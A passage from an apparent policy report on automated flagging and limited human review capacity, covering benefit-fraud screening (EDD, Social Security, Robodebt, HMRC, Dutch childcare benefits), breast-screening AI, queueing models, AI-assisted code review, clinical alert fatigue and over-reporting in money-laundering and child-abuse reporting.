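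The true precision was probably below 45%, because that figure treats everyone who failed to verify their identity as a fraudster. The Legislative Analyst's Office makes the same objection to EDD's fraud estimates for the regular state programme. Many of the suspects had already used up their benefits and had no reason to log in again, and others may have given up after failing to get their documents through. An agency that counts everyone who doesn't verify as a fraudster will overestimate its precision, especially when its checks are hard to pass.

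People did no better than the software when they screened too many applicants. Before the freeze, EDD staff checked the identity details of about 40% of all applicants by hand and found one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged. In the summer of 2020, staff received an average of 24,000 claims a day and could process about 2,000.

### Telephone claims at Social Security

In spring 2025, the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, came under pressure to find phone fraud. An engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. The agency's own figure was that 40% of bank-detail fraud involved a phone call. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) compares the two claims. Only the engineer's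 claim is about precision, because it gives the share of calls that were fraudulent. The agency's figure could be true even if very few calls were.

From 14 April, the Social Security Administration ran every new telephone claim through software that looked for unusual patterns in the person's account. Anyone the software flagged had to prove their identity in person (Social Security Administration, 2025). The agency expected perhaps 70,000 flags a year among 4.5 million telephone claims, or about 1.6% (The Signal, *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing*, 2025).

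Staff had to hold each claim for up to three working days while the check ran. According to an internal Social Security Administration (2025) memo of 9 May, this cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%, in a period of record new claims. The memo reported "no appreciable results in terms of actual fraud" and no flagged case with a high probability of fraud. According to other internal documents, described in Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the check flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims, and two had a high probability of fraud. If it flagged close to 1,100 claims, about one in 550 flags pointed to likely fraud. The agency ended the hold in mid-May, a month after it began.

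The flags affected few people, but the hold affected everyone who claimed by phone, so it was a far larger burden overall than the false alarms. This is easy to overlook when one judges a screening tool only by its precision.

The checks on changes of bank details had a stronger justification. The SSA Office of the Inspector General estimated that unauthorised changes had diverted $2.2 million from about 1,197 people in the last three months of 2023. The agency told Nextgov/FCW that its new tools had flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers in four weeks and saved an estimated $19.9 million. Up to 72% of these people didn't try again, which the agency treated as a strong sign of fraud, but that figure would also include any genuine callers who gave up. The estimated savings are about nine times the inspector general's estimate of losses for a whole quarter. A rise in fraud allegations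 since 2023 may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

### What it costs to pay without checking

Wrongful flags are not a reason for agencies to stop checking claims. During the pandemic, a few years after MiDAS, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off a screening tool called Fraud Manager for a time to pay people faster, and money went to fraudsters, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Up to $8.51B in Michigan jobless benefits lost to fraudsters*. The consultancy Deloitte found in an audit that the state had paid about $8.5 billion on claims that were probably fraudulent between March 2020 and September 2021, Michigan Public (2021) reports. Deloitte also estimated that the state had avoided paying another $43.7 billion. Even if many of the blocked claims were genuine, the checks probably saved far more than MiDAS's wrongful penalties had cost people in cash.

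California's state auditor found that about $10.4 billion of the $111 billion EDD paid out went to claims that EDD later considered possibly fraudulent. About $1 billion of this went out after staff removed a safeguard without understanding what it did, and they didn't notice for more than four months. EDD also paid an estimated $810 million on claims in the names of people in prison, because it didn't regularly compare its claims with prison records. That comparison would have flagged few innocent people, since the state already has the records. EDD said in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *More than 800K California EDD claims paid out more than 21 days* that its new identity check stopped more than 357,000 fraudulent attempts between October and December 2020.

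The losses were so large partly because the base rate of fraud had jumped, mainly in a temporary federal programme for the self-employed. That programme let people backdate claims for thousands of dollars, and there was no employer who could contradict them. EDD estimated that it accounted for 94% of the suspected fraud, or $18.7 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought fraud in the regular state programme might have been as low as $100 million out of $35 billion.

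The $18.7 billion was about 13% of all federal benefits paid, and $100 million is about 0.3% of state benefits. If those shares were base rates, a system with the invented agency's accuracy would have a precision of 73% on federal claims and 5% on state ones. EDD also reduced the fraud without judging anyone individually, by ending the automatic backdating of claims, after which the number of suspicious new claims fell sharply.

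### Why false alarms stayed level in Swedish breast screening

Breast cancer screening has a lower base rate than screening for overpayments, and a wrong flag is frightening. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other group, an AI system rated each scan, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) reports how many women were called back for further tests.

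| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of callbacks | 30% | 26% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The group with AI had 83 more callbacks and 76 more cancers, so nearly all the additional callbacks were right. The exact share is uncertain because it comes from a small difference between two groups of different women, and the trial can't rule out an increase in false alarms of up to 11%. The final results are consistent with this, though. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same women after follow-up for cancers that appeared between screenings. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8%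 without.

All the women would have had a mammogram without the AI, so the base rate stayed the same. An agency that goes from 50,000 files to 1,000,000 adds weaker cases, but here those cases were already being screened. The AI saved radiologists time on scans that looked safe, where one reader was enough, and they could spend that time on the doubtful ones. A radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back.

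AI systems that work alone raise more false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies and found that these systems wrongly flagged 7.6% of healthy women on average. At that rate, about 4,000 women in the trial's AI group would have had a false alarm instead of 772. The studies varied a lot, so the average doesn't predict the rate for any one system. When radiologists used AI as part of their normal reading, the number of callbacks changed little overall.

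An agency can get some of the same benefit from a second check if it uses different evidence. In a crackdown on child benefit fraud, Britain's tax department, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped payments to families whose travel data suggested they had left the country. Payroll records could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain, but HMRC dropped that check because it lacked experienced staff, according to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026), which reports on a National Audit Office investigation. The scheme affected about 23,000 families, though that isn't a count of proven errors. The auditors thought HMRC was right to look for new methods but linked its mistakes to the staffing problems, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*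 (2026).

Suppose the invented agency checks its 67,000 flags against payroll data, which keeps 90% of the right flags and removes 80% of the wrong ones. That leaves 16,200 right flags and 9,800 wrong ones, a precision of 62%, slightly better than its staff managed by hand. Reviewing these 26,000 cases would still take 104,000 hours, and the reviewers have 25,000 hours available.

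## Waiting, rework and thinner checking at the next human stage

The benefits agency's reviewers can finish 6,250 files a year. They could get through 6,000 flags, but the average person would wait about six times as long for a review to start as when the agency raised 5,000. At 67,000 flags, the backlog would keep growing unless reviewers spent far less time on each file.

### Why waits jump before the hours run out

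Flagged files arrive irregularly, and some take much longer to review than others. A reviewer with nothing to do on Tuesday can't save those hours for a rush on Thursday. An office with many spare hours clears a rush within days, but one with few is still working through it when the next rush arrives.

The simplest queueing model has a single reviewer, files that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around an average S. Let W be the average wait before a review starts and L the average number of files in the office. A new file has to wait for all of them, so W = L × S. (A half-finished file counts in full because, in this model, the hours already spent on it give no clue to how many remain.) By Little's law, L equals the arrival rate λ times the average time a file spends in the office, so L = λ(W + S). Since λS is the utilisation ρ, combining the two gives W = ρ(W + S), or

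W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × S

Suppose the agency assigns each flagged file to one reviewer when it arrives, so every reviewer has a separate queue. An average review still takes four hours.

| Flags a year | Utilisation | Average wait, in reviews | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 80% | 4 | 16 |
| 5,625 | 90% | 9 | 36 |
| 6,000 | 96% | 24 | 96 |
| 6,188 | 99% | 99 | 396 |

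A 20% increase in flags, from 5,000 to 6,000, lengthens the average wait from two working days to twelve. If reviewers shared one pile, waits would be shorter because a file would wait only when every reviewer was busy, but they would rise even more steeply as the spare hours ran out. These waits are long-run averages that an office that has just become this busy may take years to reach, so a short pilot will understate the problem.

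Above 100% utilization, the average wait never settles because the backlog keeps growing. The 67,000 flags need 268,000 hours of review and the reviewers have 25,000, so at the end of the first year 60,750 files are still waiting. Someone flagged on the last day would wait nearly ten years. To keep up, reviewers would have to spend 22 minutes on each file instead of four hours. That's enough to read the file, but hardly enough to ask for bank statements, go through them and work out the correct amount.

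Rushed reviews also create rework. If 5% of the files come back because the decision was wrong, and each then gets a full four-hour review, rework takes an average of 12 minutes per flag and leaves only ten minutes for the first review. If a little over 9% come back, rework takes all of the reviewers' time for the year. Shorter first reviews will probably cause more mistakes, so the agency can't find the right review time by dividing the available hours by the number of files.

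### A faster average task and a longer queue

Bartolucci and Vivo study rework in offices where AI drafts the work and a person checks it. In their main example, a case done by hand takes about an hour, with little variation. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, but misses an error in 15% of them, which later takes about two hours and 20 minutes to fix. The average case takes 0.85 hours, a saving of 15%. However, the time per case varies much more, because 85% of cases take half an hour and the rest take nearly three hours.

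Their formula for the average wait adds a factor for this variation:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

As before, m is the average human hours per case and C is the team's capacity. The new term c² is the variance of the time per case divided by the square of the average time. It would be 0 if every case took equally long, and it is 1 in the simplest model. Here c² is 0.10 for cases done by hand and 1.25 for cases done with AI. Variation lengthens the queue because one three-hour case holds up every case behind it, and new cases are more likely to arrive during a long case than during a short one.

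AI shortens the average wait only if

(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) < (m_H/m_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H)

where A stands for work with AI and H for work by hand. The left side is how much more variable the work becomes, 2.05 in this example. The right side is how much extra variation the queue can absorb. It grows with the time saved, and it grows when the manual team is nearly overloaded, since a small saving then frees a large part of the few spare hours. At half load the right side is 1.59, so AI makes the wait longer. At 90% it is 3.25, so AI makes the wait shorter.

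The table sets the team's capacity at one hour of work per hour. Its last two columns add the time spent on the case itself.

| Cases arriving per hour | Wait by hand (hours) | Wait with AI | Arrival to finish, by hand | Arrival to finish, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 | 5.95 | 3.96 |

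At 0.5 cases an hour, the wait is about 29% longer with AI, and AI shortens it only above about 0.76 cases an hour. But AI never increases the total time from arrival to finish by more than about 1% in this example. The example is therefore better evidence that a 15% saving can disappear than that people will wait much longer.

Offices that buy AI to deal with a backlog are usually busy, and in the model AI helps busy offices. But the model keeps the number of cases fixed, and Bartolucci and Vivo leave the response of demand for future work. At 0.8 cases an hour, 2.5% more cases would cancel the gain in waiting time, and 10% more would make the wait 29% longer than if the work were done by hand.

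Batching lengthens waits at any level of utilisation. John Kingman's approximation for irregular arrivals replaces the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how bunched the arrivals are. If the agency raised its old 5,000 flags in twelve monthly runs, each run would bring 417 files at once and keep the reviewers busy for 80% of the month. The average file would wait about eight working days instead of two, though the reviewers' total work would be the same.

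An office can check the condition with its own records only if it follows cases after they leave the desk. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look cheaper than it is if the cost of errors falls on customers, another department or next year's figures. A benefits agency that times its reviewers but ignores claimants' appeals would make this mistake.

### Why a busy reviewer checks fewer cases

So far the reviewer has spent the same half hour on every draft. Real reviewers glance at a draft and decide how closely to read it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's second result, π is the reviewer's estimate, after that glance, of the probability that the draft is wrong, and K is what an error costs if it gets through. Review skill, κ, is the rate at which checking removes the risk, so that after r hours a probability of πe^(−κr) remains. An hour of the reviewer's time costs θ, because other cases wait while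 the reviewer reads this one. The reviewer chooses r to minimise

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

At the start, checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour and costs θ per hour. It is worth starting only if κKπ is larger than θ, that is, if

π > θ / (κK)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time for a draft above this threshold, r = ln(κKπ/θ)/κ.

Suppose an escaped error costs $1,000, κ is 2, and an hour of reviewer time costs $40 when the queue is short. The reviewer checks every draft with more than a 2% risk of error and spends 81 minutes on one with a 30% risk. If a long queue raises the cost of that hour to $400, the threshold rises to 20%. The draft with a 30% risk now gets 12 minutes, and a draft with a 15% risk, which used to get an hour, goes through unread.

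The cost of an hour can easily rise that much. In the model, this cost is the delay the hour causes to all the other cases, which grows with 1/(1 − ρ)². If arrivals take a team from 80% to 96% utilisation and the reviewers go on working as before, the cost becomes about 43 times as high. Reviewers respond by checking less, which brings it down again. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, a shift towards riskier drafts raises utilisation only from 50% to 62%, but the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so reviewers become less careful when more of the drafts are wrong.

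This behaviour is rational only for whoever bears the costs in K. If the agency counts its own correction work but not a claimant's lost rent money, it sets K too low, and halving K doubles the threshold. A fixed threshold also helps cheats, who can learn which cases nobody reads. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random where people try to get past the reviewer.

Skimming to keep up differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer unchecked even when there is time and evidence to check it. A reviewer who skims for this reason will read more carefully once the queue shrinks, and even under pressure will give the riskiest cases the most time. A reviewer with automation bias would approve an obviously doubtful case even when the queue is short. Hiring more reviewers would fix the skimming but do little about automation bias, so an agency needs to know which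 problem it has. It can compare reviews from busy and quiet weeks, or add cases with known errors to the queue and see whether reviewers miss even the obvious ones.

### Code review after AI coding tools

Software companies have some of the best data on this because their systems record who checked what and when. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reads it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

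| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect if each person had a fixed amount of attention. Total volume tripled, and roughly nine times as many changes as before were merged without any human review.

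AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, but went through no more rounds of revision. The queue for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier speed, and the company kept pace by having more work bypass its human reviewers.

Reviewers gave less attention to all changes, which looks more like skimming than automation bias. AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review and attracted about 9% more comments, so reviewers didn't trust the AI more than they trusted colleagues. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the company decided which changes to label as AI-written.

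It's harder to say how much harm the thinner checking did. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, perhaps because the changes reviewers skipped were mostly harmless, as they would be under the threshold rule. But this measure counts only faults that somebody noticed and reversed, and He and colleagues caution that it misses other defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

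Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter in public AI research projects. Reviewers looked at about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, and people who submitted very large numbers of changes got a review less than 30% of the time, whether or not they used AI. The volume from one person therefore seems to matter more than whether AI wrote the code. Comments per thousand lines also fell by about half from early 2024.

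Data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, show a similar pattern. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Faros found in 2025 that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, that these were 154% larger on average, and that review took 91% longer. Even if none of the extra time was waiting, reviewers spent about a quarter less time per line. Standard measures of how quickly and reliably the organisations delivered software did not improve.

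For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and blamed the number and size of pull requests and authors who took too little care over what they submitted. In the survey, 71% said they now concentrated more on design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some of the thinner checking is therefore deliberate, since many reviewers leave small errors to software. But 56% also said they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem, which is slow work that a busy reviewer may be tempted to skip. Those who used AI to review found it no easier to keep up. The survey's response rate was 9%, and people with strong feelings about reviewing were probably more likely to reply.

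Some firms have decided to drop human review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, requires human review of every change.

### Warnings that doctors click away

Hospitals had this problem long before generative AI. Their software warns doctors when a prescription may clash with an allergy or another drug, and doctors can override the warning. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of studies, quotes a definition of alert fatigue as doctors' declining response to a type of alert they see repeatedly. At two large American teaching hospitals, doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

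These override rates prove little on their own. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. Only about four of the 48 mattered, so a doctor could correctly override all the others and have an override rate of 92%. For this reason, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed whether doctors were right to override alerts, as well as how often they did it.

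Data from an emergency department provide a better test of the threshold rule. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* counted 102,887 alerts, of which doctors overrode 64%. They overrode 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Doctors were therefore paying more attention where an error would do more harm, as we would expect if they were skimming, but the difference is modest and they still dismissed most alerts for their sickest patients. Trainees overrode 64% and senior doctors 56%. Senior doctors may be better at spotting useful warnings, but they also received far fewer alerts.

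*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways alert fatigue can arise. Doctors may have too much to do to sort useful alerts from useless ones, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen too often. *Using shared clinical decision support* reports that Ancker and colleagues found doctors paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them, which points to overload. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed a hospital for 18 months and found that override rates rose most among doctors who received the most alerts, a result that fits either explanation.

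Repetition can turn a sensible response into a bad habit. If nearly every alert of some type has been wrong, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be wrong and only glance at it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become automatic, so that doctors also dismiss the rare alert that could have prevented harm. At that point they have stopped estimating the risk, and a shorter queue may not restore their attention. This is the reverse of automation bias, since the doctors trust the machine too little. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system to send 75% fewer, and doctors accepted the new system better.

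Reviewers at the benefits agency could develop the same habit. With a precision of 27%, they would find nothing wrong in nearly three files out of four. A reviewer with 22 minutes per file might soon come to expect no overpayment and clear some of the 18,000 people who were overpaid.

### More reports and less information

Some who send flags have good reason to send too many. Banks must report transfers that look like money laundering, and the authorities use the reports to decide what to investigate. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the authorities fine banks for failing to report laundering but not for reporting innocent customers.

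In the model, a bank gets a signal that a transfer is suspicious or not, and the signal is right more often than wrong. The authorities see only whether the bank filed a report. Suppose 2% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A suspicious transfer then has a 15.5% chance of being laundering, and an unsuspicious one a 0.2% chance. In simplified form, the bank files a report if

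cost of a report < chance of laundering × chance that the authorities find out × fine

If a report costs a bank $50, and laundering it fails to report has a 1% chance of being discovered and bringing a $1 million fine, it pays to report any transfer with more than a 0.5% chance of being laundering. The bank then reports only the suspicious transfers. If the fine is $25 million, which is what Riggs Bank in Washington paid, the cut-off falls to 0.02% and the bank reports everything. The authorities then learn nothing from the reports, because a reported transfer has the same 2% chance of being laundering as one picked at random.

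Takáts was writing about fines, but cheaper drafting has the same effect in this calculation. If AI cuts the cost of a report from $50 to $2, the cut-off falls to 0.02% even if the fine stays at $1 million. In both cases the bank acts rationally, and so does an investigator who stops reading the reports closely.

Takáts points to the United States, where fines and reports both rose over about ten years while prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Prosecutions can fall for many other reasons, so this is suggestive at best. Later evidence from Italy goes against the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections with other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones.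 An inspection may teach a bank what to look for, which a fine alone doesn't, so pressure to report need not swamp the authorities with poor reports. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks pay something for diluting everyone else's reports.

American technology companies' reports of suspected child sexual abuse material raise the same problem with much more at stake. Companies must send them to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police around the world. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Its staff and systems identified more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. About 1.9 million reports were traced to a particular American state, more than 5,000 a day for local investigators.

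More than 1.1 million of the 21.3 million came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible abuse material in data for training AI. None of Amazon's reports contained information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* describes NCMEC's complaints about several companies, including Meta, whose tool for finding users who lie about their age produced false alarms, and whose duplicate and fragmented reports strained NCMEC and the police. NCMEC wrote that incomplete reports waste "valuable and limited law enforcement resources" (quoted in Capitol Releases, 2026).

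In a May 2026 reply to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta acknowledged that in many countries the reports can arrive faster than police can assess them. It pointed to a police training programme that it runs with NCMEC and another charity.

Amazon's million reports were probably the least harmful kind of extra report, because investigators could recognise them as useless and set them aside together. A false alarm that includes a name and a location takes far more work, since somebody has to investigate it to find out that it is false. Duplicates fall between the two. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025, 13.9 million were unique, and NCMEC uses software to recognise the ones its analysts have already labelled, so that staff can look at new images.

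Companies have some control over the volume. After Grassley wrote to eight of them in April 2026, NCMEC said that each had significantly improved its reports and that police were getting more they could act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

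## What happens to cases that nobody has time to examine

At four hours a file, the invented agency's reviewers leave 60,750 of the year's 67,000 flagged files unopened. The agency still has to either pay the people in those files, stop paying them or ask for money back. The result for nine in ten flagged people therefore depends on the default outcome, which is what the agency does with a case that nobody examines.

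Suppose the reviewers pick files at random, so the unopened ones have the same mix of right and wrong flags as the whole pile.

| Default for the 60,750 unopened files | About 16,300 people who were overpaid | About 44,400 people who were paid correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Demand the money back | Have to repay it | Get a demand for money they don't owe |
| Do nothing | Keep the money, and may face a larger debt later | Notice nothing |
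| Stop payments until someone reviews the file | Lose all their payments, including the part they are entitled to | Lose their income, in some cases for years |

If the agency leaves unexamined files alone, it spares the innocent people in them, but it may find fewer overpayments than before it bought the system. Reviewers who opened 6,250 files at random would find about 1,700 overpaid people, compared with 3,000 a year when staff screened by hand. If they started with the riskiest files, they would find about 3,400. But starting with the riskiest files would not protect innocent people if the agency demanded money from everyone whose file was left unopened. Those files would be the weakest cases, and about 46,100 people would get a wrong demand.

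The default outcome also determines who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if nobody produces enough evidence. An agency that drops unopened cases bears the burden itself, while one that acts on them shifts both the burden and the work of examining the case to the accused. If each of the 60,750 people needs as long to clear up their own file as a reviewer would have, together they will do 243,000 hours of work that doesn't appear in any budget.

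### Robodebt: 20,000 reviews a year, then 20,000 letters a week

Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, had long compared the income people reported with what their employers told the tax office. This turned up about 300,000 mismatches a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government. The department only had enough staff to investigate about 20,000 of the riskiest, so by default nothing happened with the rest, about 14 in every 15.

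An officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, write to the employer for payroll records. These had to show income for each fortnight, because the law based benefits on fortnightly earnings. Officers could spread annual earnings evenly over the period only after trying every other way to get the real figures, according to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and other Ombudsman staff.

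In 2015 the government approved a plan to review the mismatches that officers had left unexamined. It expected 866,857 reviews to save A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 each. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, criticised this reasoning in its overview (reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, and officers had probably already found most of the money by reviewing 20,000 files for each year.

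The system went into full operation in September 2016 and sent about 20,000 letters a week. The department planned 783,000 reviews for the 2016–17 financial year, which would have taken 39 years at the old rate. Each letter asked the recipient to confirm or correct the tax office's income figure online. If the person didn't reply or accepted the figure, the system divided that income evenly among the fortnights in the employer's reporting period, which was often the whole financial year. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system raised a debt and usually added a 10% fee. The department could then send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

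Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. If the employer's dates cover the whole year, the system spreads the pay evenly across it, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The person then appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

The department had good reason to expect that most people would end up with the default, because only about 40% of the people it wrote to in its 2015 pilots got in touch. Many had stopped claiming years earlier and had since moved, so some first heard of the debt from a collection agency. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online system.

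The people who did reply overloaded the next stage. The department had left its compliance helpline number off the letters so that people would use the website. Many called the general lines instead, where they waited a long time to speak to staff who often couldn't explain the debt. Glenn describes a Mr J, who spent more than an hour and a half on three calls about a debt of A$92.28 and then went to a service centre. The department cancelled the debt once he told it what he had earned, but refused him compensation. The Royal Commission reported that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, so people ended up doing by phone some of the work it had tried to automate.

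### The Ombudsman, the court and the compensation

In his April 2017 report, Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the phone service, and the department (DHS) improved all three. But he also said the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". For anyone who hadn't replied, that information was an annual figure divided by the number of fortnights. Glenn added that the department had never estimated how many of its debts were too high. In five cases he gives as examples, the debts first totalled A$16,211, and A$1,210 after reassessment. The people in these cases had all complained, so their debts show how large an error could be but not the average error.

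Ministers and officials used the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found, in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Commission referred nobody for prosecution because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal court.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, in a case brought by a recipient named Amato, that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government had already decided to settle after its chief legal adviser reached the same view. In 2020 it promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another A$1.75 billion in debts. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

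People affected by robodebt received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share the new money, an average of A$3,800 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000, although not all of them were necessarily eligible. The compensation also had a default outcome, because people who did not register by a deadline could claim nothing, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

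### Separating the harm from volume and from method

Averaging income would have been unlawful even if the department had used it on 20,000 people a year. A slower Robodebt would have produced the same kind of wrong debt, only less often. Averaging works worst for people with irregular work, and an Austaxpolicy article points out that students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Michigan's MiDAS spread wages in much the same way and made similar mistakes.

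Other harm would have occurred even if the calculation had been sound. People would still have waited on the phone, received letters at old addresses and searched for payslips up to six years old. Glenn notes that the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some people who really had been overpaid owed so little that the Royal Commission doubted it was worth interrupting their lives to collect it.

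However, the department could not have reached that volume with the lawful method. Getting payroll records from employers was the bottleneck, and the department removed that step instead of adding staff to it. Meers and colleagues call the decision to rely on averages "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system". Because the volume depended on the method, nobody can say how much of the harm each caused.

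HMRC piloted the use of travel data to stop child benefit in 2024, before launching the full scheme in 2025. In both, it stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked parents to prove that they lived in Britain. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that 61% of the pilot's enquiries found that the parent was no longer eligible. HMRC had suspended payments to 3,656 people, so up to about 1,400 of them lost payments they were entitled to. The pilot was still considered a success, with an estimated return of £14 for every pound spent.

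The full scheme opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025. HMRC had dropped the payroll check, which in the pilot had removed 12% of matches before anyone lost money, and it now searched five years of travel instead of one. According to HMRC's March 2026 figures, reported in The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, about 13,700 families had their benefit wrongly suspended, about 9,600 were ineligible, and 500 cases were still open. One of the wrongly suspended families had missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

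At the pilot's error rate, this many enquiries would have led to about 9,300 wrongful suspensions. The other 4,400 or so are due to the changes in method, though some may not be errors, because HMRC had begun to let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. By this estimate, the higher volume accounts for about two thirds of the increase from 1,400 to 13,700.

Parents who had travelled within Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions after their child benefit payments had stopped. HMRC had expected eligible parents to face only a small administrative burden, and thought this was better than asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility regularly. That comparison is sensible when 6.9 million families receive child benefit, but the burden is small only if payments continue.

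When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it began giving parents a month to reply before suspending payment. It opened 50 new enquiries a week at first and raised this to 100 in April. At 100 a week, it would take more than four and a half years to open as many enquiries as it did in autumn 2025, although HMRC plans to speed up.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, staff did examine many of the cases, and the harm came mainly from the rules they applied. The Dutch tax authority paid parents advances towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory.

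Parents had to prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. If they couldn't account for a small part of it, the tax authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often thousands or tens of thousands of euros. In 2014 it also stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, without first examining each case. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The policy affected tens of thousands of parents and ruined many of them. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

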